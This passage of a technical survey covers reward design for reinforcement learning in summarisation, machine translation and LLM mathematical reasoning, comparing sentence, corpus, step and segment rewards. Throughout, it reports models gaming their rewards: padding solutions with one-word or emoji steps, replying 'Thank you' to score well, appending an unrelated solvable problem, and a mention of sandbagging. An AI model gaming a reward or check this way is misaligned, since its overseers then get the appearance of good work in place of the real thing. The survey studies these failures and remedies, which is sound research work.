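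Without a length limit, the summaries grew rapidly because a longer text is more likely to contain something that helps the prediction. Arora and colleagues added a penalty of 0.00001 times the square of the number of tokens above 150. A 250-token summary loses 0.1, and a 450-token summary loses 0.9, nearly the whole reward for a correct prediction. The model also began adding lists of jobs the person might like, which the source data did not always support. The lists appeared in a separate paragraph, so a penalty for writing more than one paragraph stopped them.

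A more detailed reward was easier to hack. It used the difference between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so the reward for a correct prediction made with 95% confidence was about seven times as large as for one made with 60%. The model began to write arguments for a prediction instead of descriptions of the person. One summary included the claim that "the relevance score for these job types is extremely high". The reward kept rising during training, but when another language model assessed the summaries, they scored 84.7% for accuracy and 75% for conciseness, compared with 89.5% and 94% for the simpler reward.

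Summaries from the model trained on the simpler reward improved LinkedIn's predictions of whether people will engage with a job advertisement. The probability of ranking a positive example above a negative one rose from 0.743 to 0.769. In a two-week live test, job applications rose by 1.2%.

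## Sentence scores and corpus scores in machine translation

In machine translation, the complete output is usually one sentence, so the mismatch is between a sentence-level reward and a corpus-level metric. BLEU, the standard metric for many years, gives a single score to a whole test set of hundreds or thousands of sentences, while a training reward has to score each translation separately.

### How BLEU scores a test set

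BLEU compares sequences of one to four words. For each length n, the precision $p_n$ is the share of n-word sequences in the translations that match the reference translations, with both counts summed over the whole test set. BLEU does not measure recall. Instead, a brevity penalty lowers the score if the translations are shorter in total than the references. If the translations have c words in total and the references have r,

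$$\text{BLEU}=\min\big(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\big)\times(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}$$

Translations that are 10% too short therefore lose about a tenth of their score.

The corpus score is not the mean of the sentence scores. In the example below, the test set has two sentences, each with a ten-word reference, and the score uses only single words.

| System | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Mean sentence score | Corpus score |
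|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 of 10 words match: 0.900 | 4 of 10 words match: 0.400 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| Y | 10 of 14 words match: 0.714 | 4 of 6 words match: 0.342 | 0.528 | 0.700 |

System Y scores lower on both sentences but higher on the test set. Its six-word translation of sentence 2 loses almost half its score to the brevity penalty when scored alone. In the corpus score, the four extra words in sentence 1 offset the four missing from sentence 2, so there is no penalty. Pooling the match counts also gives longer translations more weight, but this has little effect here. Without the brevity penalty, Y's mean sentence score would be 0.690.

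The same thing happens with real systems. Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues, in *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*, tuned one Arabic–English system for news, one for weblogs and one for a mixture of both. Each specialised system beat the mixed system on its own kind of text, but on the combined test set the mixed system scored one BLEU point higher than the combined output of the two specialised systems. The mixed system wrote about 1.35 English words per Arabic word for both kinds of text, which was long for news and short for weblogs. News was easier to translate, so the mixed system produced more of its words where they were likely to match the reference translations.

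In another test, Chiang and colleagues allowed a Chinese–English system to leave whole sentences untranslated. It skipped 8–10% of its input, and BLEU did not fall significantly. They propose a stricter brevity penalty that counts each translation's length only up to the length of its reference, so extra words in one sentence cannot make up for missing words in another. In the example, this lowers Y's corpus score from 0.700 to 0.545, below X's.

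Corpus BLEU is therefore a less convincing target than summary-level ROUGE. People read a summary as a whole, so one sentence can reasonably supply what another lacks. They don't read a test set that way, and someone who needs the translation of one sentence gains nothing from extra words in the translation of another.

### Tuning on the corpus score

Before neural networks, translation systems ranked candidate translations by a weighted sum of a few features, such as the probability of each phrase translation and the fluency of the result. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced a way to choose the weights by their effect on the score of a whole tuning set. Neubig and Watanabe count this work among the foundations of the field in *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* (2016).

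The method first lists many candidate translations of each sentence. As one weight changes, the top candidate in a list changes only at certain values. The corpus score is constant between those values, so the search can find the best interval by checking each one, without a gradient. The system then produces new candidates with the new weights, and the process repeats.

This works for a handful of weights but not for hundreds or thousands, let alone the millions in a neural network. Methods that could handle more weights often learned from one sentence at a time, so they needed a score for each sentence.

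### Smoothing and short translations

Plain BLEU works badly on single sentences because the formula multiplies the four precisions. Suppose a ten-word translation shares six words, three word pairs and one three-word sequence with its reference, but no four-word sequence. Its BLEU score is zero, the same as for a translation with no matching words.

BLEU+1, a smoothed version of BLEU, avoids this by adding one to both the number of matches and the total for each sequence length. This translation then scores 0.290 if it is as long as its reference. In the version that also smooths single words, a ten-word translation with no matches still scores 0.106.

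In *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012) studied pairwise ranking optimisation (PRO), which learns weights by comparing pairs of candidate translations. Like reinforcement learning, PRO needs a score for each sentence. They tuned Arabic–English systems with BLEU+1, then with a score that approximates corpus BLEU by adding each sentence's counts to running totals from other sentences. The table shows results on the tuning sets, averaged over three runs. A length ratio of 1 means the translations have as many words as the references.

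| Tuning set | Score used for tuning | Length ratio | Mean sentence BLEU | Corpus BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and web text | Sentence | 0.981 | 46.20 | 45.65 |
| News and web text | Corpus | 1.000 | 45.83 | 45.83 |
| Talks, first set | Sentence | 0.958 | 32.03 | 26.96 |
| Talks, first set | Corpus | 1.000 | 31.50 | 27.06 |
| Talks, second set | Sentence | 0.952 | 31.35 | 26.08 |
| Talks, second set | Corpus | 1.000 | 30.73 | 26.15 |

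Each score improved most when the system was tuned on it, but tuning on sentence scores lowered corpus BLEU by less than 0.2 points, a loss as small as in the summarisation experiments. On new text, switching to the corpus score changed BLEU by +0.14, −0.14 and +0.29. BLEU fell where the relation between source and reference lengths differed from that in the tuning set, which made the translations slightly too long.

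Nakov and colleagues give two main reasons for the short translations. First, when each sentence is scored separately, a translation that is longer than its reference loses precision, and its extra length cannot offset a short translation elsewhere. Second, BLEU+1 smooths only the precisions. Adding a match implies that the reference has an extra word, but the brevity penalty still uses the reference's original length, so the penalty is too small relative to the raised precision.

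Another tuning method, which normally produces translations of the right length, also produced translations that were too short when it used BLEU+1. Its length ratios fell from 0.998–1.006 to 0.974–0.986. PRO's translations were even shorter, so some of its bias probably comes from how it selects pairs.

One fix is to add one word to the reference length in the brevity penalty. This raised the length ratios to between 0.987 and 0.991 and improved BLEU on new text by 0.20, 0.04 and 0.65 points. The fix may work partly by overcorrecting, because a ten-word translation of a ten-word reference now loses about 10% of its score.

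Another fix adjusts each reference length according to whether the previous round of translations was too short overall, which brings some information about the corpus into the sentence score. This improved BLEU by 0.05 to 0.30 points. A third fix lets the brevity penalty become a bonus for long translations. It added 0.36 points on news and web text but made the translated talks too long, and BLEU fell by 0.71 points on one of the two test sets. Nakov and colleagues recommend trying several fixes and keeping the one whose length ratio on the tuning set is closest to 1.

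Wu and colleagues made similar adjustments for reinforcement learning, in the translation experiments where shaped and final rewards gave almost equal results. They smoothed BLEU by starting every count at one, then multiplied the score by the length of the reference. This gives long sentences more influence, roughly as they have in the corpus score, but a long translation of one sentence still can't offset a short translation of another.

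### GLEU in Google's 2016 system

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, replaced sentence BLEU with a new reward called GLEU. It counts all sequences of one to four words together, calculates precision and recall, and takes the lower of the two. If m sequences match, the translation has h sequences and the reference has g, then

$$\text{GLEU}=\min\Big(\frac mh,\frac mg\Big)=\frac{m}{\max(h,g)}$$

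The ten-word translation in the smoothing example has ten matches out of 34 sequences. If its reference also has ten words, its GLEU score is 10/34, or 0.294. GLEU needs no smoothing, because a single matching word gives a score above zero. It also needs no brevity penalty, because recall falls when a translation is too short.

After likelihood training, the model was trained by reinforcement learning with GLEU as the reward. The baseline was the mean score of 15 sampled translations, and the objective kept a small likelihood term. Averaged over eight models, BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92 for English–French. For English–German it fell from 24.67 to 24.60, although it had risen by about 0.4 points on the development set.

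Part of the French gain could also be achieved by improving the search for the best translation. When the search used only the model's probabilities, reinforcement learning raised BLEU on the development set from 30.3 to 32.0. When the search also accounted for the translation's length and how much of the source it covered, the likelihood-trained model reached 31.4 without reinforcement learning. The reinforced model gained only 0.2 points from the same kind of adjustment, so its lead shrank from 1.7 points to 0.8.

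People who knew both languages then rated English–French translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. Each neural system in this test combined eight models.

| Translation | BLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system, likelihood only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translator | – | 4.82 |

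Reinforcement learning improved BLEU but not the ratings. Wu and colleagues at Google suggest that the sample may have been too small, that raters may not notice a gain of 0.81 BLEU points, or that BLEU may not match what readers value. In the table, moving from the phrase-based system to the likelihood-trained one added 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 to the rating. As a rough estimate, another 0.81 points would add about 0.14 at the same rate. The result therefore doesn't rule out a small improvement, but it provides no evidence of one. Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data.

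### Whether the gains come from the reward

A rise in BLEU after reinforcement learning does not prove that the model learned from the reward. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) tested this by comparing a BLEU-based reward with a constant one. They trained a German–English Transformer by likelihood, then by REINFORCE. The BLEU-based reward for each word was the average BLEU score of the sentences the model produced when completing the translation from that point. BLEU on the test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with this reward and to 30.72 with a constant reward of 1.

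With a constant reward, the average REINFORCE update is zero, for the same reason that a baseline does not change the average direction, but individual updates are not zero. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Nine times out of ten it samples the likely word, and the update raises that word's score by 0.1 (times the learning rate). One time in ten it samples the other word, and the update lowers the likely word's score by 0.9. These updates cancel out over many samples, but a translation model rarely samples from the same context more than a few times during reinforcement learning, so in most contexts the likely word becomes more likely.

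Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect. It can raise BLEU if a model's first choices are usually good, and it needs no information about which translations are better. In their translation experiment, the model learned nothing when they subtracted a constant from the reward to bring its average to zero. Centring an informative reward on zero should normally improve learning, so they took this as further evidence that the gain came from something other than the reward's information about translation quality.

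They also doubt that REINFORCE can correct many of a model's errors. They simulated the choice of a single word from a vocabulary of 30,715, with a reward of 2 for the correct word, 1 for the ten words that were most probable at the start and 0 for the rest. After 100,000 steps, the correct word was the most probable only if it had started second. In their real model, when the correct word was not the first choice, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

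Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the test with two German–English models. One had already been trained on the collection of talks used for reinforcement learning, while the other had been trained on a different collection and had to adapt. The models received one reward per complete translation, and the scores are averages of three runs.

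| Training | BLEU, familiar data | BLEU, new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus a running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |

On familiar data, no method gained much, and the constant reward gained almost nothing. In the new domain, the BLEU reward clearly helped, and subtracting a running-average baseline added nearly two more points. The constant reward made the model's first choices more dominant there than any other method did, but BLEU did not rise, so making a model peakier does not necessarily improve it.

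Minimum risk training samples five translations and shifts probability towards those with higher scores, like the loss that Parnell and colleagues tested for summaries. Choshen and colleagues had proved that this method does not in general maximise the expected reward. In their example, the best value of the model's single parameter is 0.25, but training settles at about 0.295. This lowers the expected reward only slightly, from 0.5625 to about 0.5605, but they note that the two values could be much further apart in other examples. Despite its weaker guarantee, minimum risk training worked best in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments, perhaps because it compares several translations of the same sentence.

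The two papers still report conflicting results on data the model has already learned from. Kiegeland and Kreutzer did not reproduce the 0.41-point gain from a constant reward. They also found that subtracting an average reward helped, whereas Choshen and colleagues found that a similar step stopped learning. The experiments used different data and software, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Both sets of results suggest caution about half-point gains on such data, which include many of the gains in this literature. Gains of two to seven points in a new domain are much harder to explain without the reward.

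Those larger gains came from simulated feedback, a BLEU reward computed from reference translations that the model did not see. Training directly on the references reached 29.38, higher than any reward-based method. Kiegeland and Kreutzer conclude that reinforcement learning is most promising where there are no references but other feedback is available.

### Learned metrics

Learned metrics can supply such feedback. COMET and Google's MetricX are neural networks trained on people's ratings of translations, and some versions score a translation from the source sentence alone, without a reference. A test set's score is usually the average of its segment scores, and a segment is typically a single sentence. Chiang and colleagues point out that if the weights in this average do not depend on the system, the metric cannot reward a system for making one sentence longer to make up for a shorter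 one elsewhere. If the reward is the same metric, raising the average reward on a set of sentences raises the corpus score on that set by the same amount.

This removes the mismatch between sentence and corpus scores, but a learned metric is still a proxy for readers' judgments, and optimising it too hard can lower quality, as with the reward models for summaries. When the text is a whole document, scoring each sentence separately also brings back a problem from summarisation. Two translations of a technical term may both be correct, but switching between them within a document can confuse readers, and a reward computed one sentence at a time cannot penalise the switch.

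## Step and sentence rewards in training large language models

Training a large language model to solve problems or follow instructions involves the same choice as training a summariser, between rewarding the whole output and rewarding its parts. A solution to a mathematics problem may run to dozens of steps. An outcome reward scores only the final answer, often by checking it against the known solution, and so gives every step the same credit. A process reward model scores each step separately.

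Reinforcement learning still needs one total to maximise, so a designer has to decide how to combine the step scores. Each method leaves different loopholes, as these invented scores from 0 to 1 show.

| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution with one wrong step | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.7 | 2.6 | 0.65 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus four restatements at 0.9 each | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 6.2 | 0.78 | 0.2 |
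| "Thank you." | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

The restatements more than double the sum and raise the mean, even though the wrong step remains. They don't change the minimum, but a polite non-answer has a higher mean and minimum than both solutions if the reward model detects no errors in it. Language models have exploited all these kinds of loopholes in training.

### Sums

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested the simplest method, which adds the step scores to a reward for the correct answer. (This is Jiaxuan Gao, not the Leo Gao of the over-optimisation study.) They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems using PPO, a relative of GRPO that uses a critic. A correct answer earned 5, and each step earned up to 1.

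| Training reward | Accuracy on MATH, most probable answer | Accuracy on MATH, sampled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Correct answer and step scores | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| The same, with Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| The same, with Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| The same, with Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

MATH is a set of competition problems. With the plain step scores, the model did worse than before training. The table gives its accuracy after the first of five passes through the data, and accuracy fell further after that. The model had learned to pad its solutions. In its solution to one problem, finding the tenth term of a number sequence, the first five steps score between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps are each a single word or an emoji and score between 0.12 and 0.20. The solution's return was 146.42, which takes more than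 140 steps.

Empty steps may have earned reward because of how Gao and colleagues labelled the training data. A larger model tried to finish each partial solution eight times, and a step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. An empty step does not stop the larger model from reaching the right answer, so this rule will often mark it as correct.

Standardising the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* did, only delayed the failure. Accuracy fell from 29.66% after two passes to 12.36% after five. In tests on artificially padded solutions, dividing the scores by the number of steps or applying a fixed penalty could also leave some repetitive solutions with higher returns than the original.

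Clip removes the profit from padding by subtracting a threshold η from each score and capping the result at zero:

$$r'_k=\min(r_k-\eta,\,0)$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a step that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0, and a step that scores 0.2 gets −0.3. Extra steps can therefore never raise the total reward, and those that score below the threshold lower it.

Delta pays each step its own score minus the next step's score. The last step but one keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the reward for a correct answer. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7 become rewards of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. From any step before the last, the later scores cancel, and the remaining rewards add up to

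$$\alpha\, r_k+\text{reward for a correct answer}$$

where α is the weight of the step scores. Over the whole solution, only the first step's score remains, so padding cannot inflate the total.

Delta's reward resembles Bae and colleagues' shaped reward with the sign reversed. Their reward credits a sentence with the improvement from that point to the end of the summary, whereas Delta credits a step with only its own score, as if the discount factor for step scores were zero. A plausible but useless step can therefore still get more credit than a necessary step to which the reward model gives a low score.

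Under this formula, Delta also leaves a small incentive to postpone the answer, because a step before the last can earn up to 1 more than the last step. Applying Clip first removes this incentive, since no clipped score is positive. The combination had the highest accuracy for the most probable answer, but it beat the correct-answer reward by only 0.86 points.

Gao and colleagues repeated that comparison with five other models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Adding the clipped and differenced scores changed the accuracy of the most probable answer by −0.42 to +0.68 points. With 5,000 test problems, the standard error of each accuracy figure is roughly half a point, so these differences are weak evidence of an effect. The accuracy of sampled answers rose for all six models, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The two remedies prevent the collapse, but the step scores then add only a modest benefit.

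### Means

Averaging stops padding from adding up without limit, but it makes the number of steps worth manipulating. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using a reward model of twice its size. The reward model judges each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. If it accepts k of n steps, and y is 1 for a favourable verdict and 0 otherwise, one of the rewards they tested is

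$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n}+0.6\,y$$

The model learned to break simple operations into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, when it spread basic addition over several steps. If each solution had two wrong steps, the share of correct steps would rise from 89% to 95%.

That adds only about 0.02 to the reward. But when all the solutions to a problem receive the same verdict, their rewards differ only by the share of correct steps, and GRPO's normalisation magnifies even a tiny difference. Rahman and colleagues compared four ways of using the reward model, and this reward gave the lowest accuracy.

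Another method produced the opposite behaviour. It gives each of n steps a reward of 1/n if the step is correct and −1/n if it is wrong, then standardises these rewards across all the steps of all the solutions to a problem. Before standardisation, the rewards for a correct solution total 1 whether it has one step or ten. But a single step's reward of 1 is far above the average for a step, while each of the ten steps earns only 0.1. Without a penalty against doing so, the model put its entire solution into one step. The reward model usually scored the first part of that step as correct, so the solution earned the full reward.

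### Minimums

When researchers use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they often rank each solution by its lowest step score, since one wrong step can invalidate the rest. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, brought this rule into training with a method called PURE. If w is the step with the lowest score, the return from step t is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n)&\text{if } t\le w\\[2pt]0&\text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

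Suppose four steps score 0.8, 0.7, −0.6 and 0.5. Summing the scores from each step onwards gives returns of 1.4, 0.6, −0.1 and 0.5, so if no baseline is subtracted, training makes the first two steps more probable even though they lead to an error in the third. Using the minimum score instead of the sum gives returns of −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and 0, so the first three steps become less probable and the fourth is neither rewarded nor penalized.

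In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation of the minimum score. It multiplies each score by a weight that grows rapidly as the score falls, so nearly all the weight goes to the worst step. The rest of the training program can then add up the rewards as usual.

In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a solution begins with three steps of general planning, which score well, and then makes mistakes in the calculation. Summed rewards encourage the planning and discourage the calculation, so the model learns to plan without solving anything. Training with summed rewards collapsed by training step 25. By training step 80, average accuracy had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

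Training on the minimum remained stable for more than 200 steps. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training | Step scores only | Correct answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The paper reports an average of 49.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with step scores only, but the five results average 48.3, the same as with correct answers only. However, runs that used step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one test set. That comparison leaves out the resources needed for the reward model, which Cheng and colleagues trained on a large collection of human judgements of individual reasoning steps.

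The combined reward's results are impressive because it used known answers for only 800 of about 8,000 training problems. But its average accuracy of 53.3% across the five test sets depends heavily on AMC23, which has only 40 problems. Accuracy there was 82.5%, compared with 60.0% for either reward alone, a difference of nine problems. On the other four sets, the combined reward averaged about 46.0%, compared with 45.3% for the reward based only on correct answers.

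The table also reports each run's best saved version, so it does not show a later failure. At about step 270, the model trained only on step scores began to output "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model processes text from left to right, so it cannot detect that no solution will follow and gives these openings high scores. Using the lowest step score as the reward strengthens the incentive for such answers, because an answer with almost no content has few steps that could score badly. Adding the 800 known answers prevented this failure in the main experiment.

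### Differences

Paying for changes in a measure of progress should discourage both padding and stalling, since neither makes progress. Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, apply this idea to mathematical reasoning. They divide each solution into segments at points where the model is uncertain about the next word. At each boundary, they make the model answer immediately, several times, in at most 16 tokens. The share of correct answers is the potential Φ, and the advantage of segment k is

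$$A_k=R+\alpha\big(\gamma_k\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big)$$

where R is the reward for the final answer and α is 0.3. The discount γₖ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. A very short segment that raises the potential from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore earns 0.30 before multiplication by α, and a long one earns 0.22. A long segment that leaves the potential at 0.8 loses 0.08.

Ai and colleagues compared SHAPE with GRPO on three models of 1.5 or 4 billion parameters. With SHAPE, average accuracy on five test sets was 2.6, 3.8 and 3.1 points higher, and solutions were 23% to 32% shorter. SHAPE also beat MRT, an earlier method that adds a bonus for the gap between the final result and the potential at the start of each segment. Ai and colleagues argue that MRT can encourage "sandbagging", in which a model moves into a weak position to get a larger bonus for recovering. SHAPE penalizes the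 initial drop in potential.

The shaping theorem guarantees that potential-based rewards leave the best policy unchanged, but SHAPE does not meet its conditions. Mathematical reasoning with a single final reward has no discount, so shaping with a discount below 1 leaves a remainder. Over a solution with K segments, the shaping terms sum to

$$\Phi(s_{K+1})-\Phi(s_1)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}(1-\gamma_k)\Phi(s_{k+1})$$

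The last sum penalizes long segments, and the penalty is larger when the model is already close to an answer. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that this changes the original policy, which they do deliberately to get shorter solutions. They prove that a correct solution still always earns more total reward than an incorrect one.

SHAPE also adds each difference to the advantage of a single segment, without adding up the differences that follow, so the cancellation behind the theorem does not occur in the update. Another argument still supports adding the differences. If the potential were exactly the model's expected final reward, an undiscounted change in it would be the segment's true advantage, and adding this would strengthen the average update without changing its direction. But forced answers measure whether the model can answer now, which is slightly different from its expected final reward,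 and a segment that does necessary groundwork may not raise that measure at all.

A potential that changes during training can also prevent the cancellation, which requires each state's potential to have the same value when the model enters the state and when it leaves. If the potential is estimated at 0.6 on arrival and 0.5 on departure, 0.1 is left over. Updating a reward model between episodes doesn't cause this problem, but updating it within an episode or making a fresh estimate for each transition does. Random errors average out over many samples, but systematic errors can favour particular solutions.

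Normalisation can break the cancellation even when the potential and the discount are correct. Suppose the shaping rewards add up to 0.6 in both a three-step and a six-step solution, and the training procedure subtracts an average of 0.1 from every step. The totals become 0.3 and 0, so the three-step solution now scores higher. Cheng and colleagues ran into the same problem with PURE when they tried subtracting the average reward per step as a baseline. The model began to write single, extremely long steps. They solved this by using a baseline that does not depend on how the model divides its answer into steps.

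### Redistributing one score

The total is also safe from padding if the designer starts with one score for the whole response and divides it among the parts. In *SCAR*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide a reward model's score using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a group's earnings. The Shapley value of a part is the average amount it adds to the score over all the orders in which the parts could join. For N parts, and with v(S) as the score of a subset S, the value of part i is

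$$\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Cao and colleagues obtain v(S) by blanking out the other parts of the response and scoring what is left. For the earlier three-sentence summary of A, B and C, with ROUGE-1 as the score, this gives:

| Sentence | Score alone | Change when added last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.750 | −0.104 | 0.270 |
| B | 0.625 | −0.195 | 0.162 |
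| C | 0.500 | +0.169 | 0.282 |

The values add up to the summary's score of 0.714. C gets the most credit, although it has the lowest individual score. B gets a positive share even though removing it would raise the summary's score to 0.909, because B raises the score in the orders where it comes before A.

Cao and colleagues prove that redistribution preserves the best policy, since every response keeps its original total when there is no discount. However, the usual update credits a choice only with the rewards from that point on, so the guarantee can fail. If the model has already written A and C, adding B earns 0.162 and stopping earns nothing. Adding B also lowers the shares of A and C from 0.580 and 0.330 to 0.270 and 0.282, but the credit for adding B leaves out this loss because those rewards belong to earlier steps. Delta has a similar flaw, because its reward for one step depends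 on a step the model has not yet written.

The paper reports no such failure, and its summaries were capped at 53 tokens, which limits padding. On Reddit posts, SCAR reached an average reward of 4.35, compared with 1.60 for a single reward at the end. A higher score from the reward model used in training could partly reflect over-optimisation, but an independent language model also chose SCAR's summaries in 61.2% of comparisons and its instruction-following responses in 56.3%.

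Computing the shares is slow. On the summarisation task, 1,000 training steps took 48 hours on one graphics processor when each token was a separate part, and seven hours when each phrase was. With phrases, SCAR reached higher rewards than training with a single final reward did in the same computing time. SCAR needs a reward model that can score incomplete text, so it cannot use a program that only checks final answers.

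Other researchers train a reward model to score the parts directly, using only people's choices between complete responses. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, define the reward for a sentence as the change it makes to the model's score. They add up these changes with learned weights and fit the total to people's choices. The weights are essential because with equal weights the intermediate scores cancel, leaving an ordinary score for the whole response.

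Qiu and colleagues' sentence-level reward model was 2.7% more accurate on average than a whole-response model on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two responses higher. The benefit in training is less certain. A judge model chose responses from the sentence-trained system 58.5% of the time, but only 51.4% after an adjustment for length, which is indistinguishable from an even split with 805 prompts. When both systems used the same sentence-level reward model, the one that received rewards sentence by sentence won 55.8% of comparisons with the one that received them all at the end, or 53.4% after the length adjustment.

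In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) use shorter segments, starting a new one wherever the next token is hard to predict. They trained a 3.8-billion-parameter model with rewards at several levels and measured how often a judge preferred its responses to a reference model's, again adjusting for length.

| Unit that receives a reward | Length-adjusted win rate | Average length in characters |
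|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.89 | 1,473 |
| Whole response | 27.05 | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | 2,626 |
| Segment | 31.05 | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.82 | 1,940 |

Sentence rewards produced the longest responses and did slightly worse than a single reward for the whole response. The sentences were often only clauses, because the procedure also split the text at commas and colons. Segment rewards did best. With two other models, they also beat whole-response rewards, by 6.8 and 3.9 points.

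In the segment method, Yin and colleagues fit the average segment reward to people's choices, but reinforcement learning maximises the sum. If a typical segment has a positive reward, longer responses receive more total reward even when their segments are no better on average. To correct for this, the method normalises each segment's reward by subtracting the average expected at that position in the response and dividing by the expected spread. Without normalisation, the win rate fell to 19.64%, well below that of a single reward. Two simpler kinds of normalisation gave similar win rates, 17.34% and 20.30%.

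Results also depend on what the reward model has learned to score. When Yin and colleagues used a whole-response reward model to score segments, the win rate fell to 14.39%, lower than before training, and the average response shrank to 691 characters. Qiu and colleagues saw a similar problem when they took differences between a whole-response model's scores for unfinished text. Their own system won 76.5% of comparisons against the system this produced.

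### The case for outcome rewards alone

The best-known argument for rewarding only the outcome comes from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. For reasoning problems, its developers rewarded correct final answers and the required format, without a learned reward model. Training an early version this way raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to over 70%. Cheng and colleagues point out that DeepSeek lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. The developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. They also feared that models would exploit a learned reward and that retraining the reward model would complicate training.

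Experiments by Gao and colleagues support part of this case. When a program can check the final answer, adding a learned score for the whole solution does not improve accuracy (30.57% with it, 30.58% without), and even carefully bounded step scores add little. A reward for a correct answer also cannot grow with the length of the solution.

Rewarding correct answers has loopholes too, since a bad solution can still reach the right answer. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, which combined a reward for correct answers with step scores at double their usual weight, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that ended with the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates.

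A reward model that scores the whole solution is easier to exploit. When Rahman and colleagues did not enforce a strict format, their model attempted the assigned problem and then added an unrelated one that it could solve. The reward model scored the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the assigned problems fell almost to zero.

With the format enforced, however, training on a single verdict from their process reward model gave an average accuracy of 47.4% on six test sets, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers. The gap was similar when they averaged 16 attempts at each problem. The reward model had learned from the judgements of a still larger model, so its verdicts may have contained information that an answer check lacks.

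Judging the steps still helped, even though the reward came only once. On three of the test sets, accuracy was 41.1% when the reward model explained and judged every step before its verdict, and 33.5% when it gave only a verdict. Rahman and colleagues then used the step judgements to avoid rewarding wrong steps in successful solutions or penalizing correct steps in failed ones. This raised accuracy to 44.0%, but without a penalty on the number of steps, this method also led the model to write longer and longer solutions.
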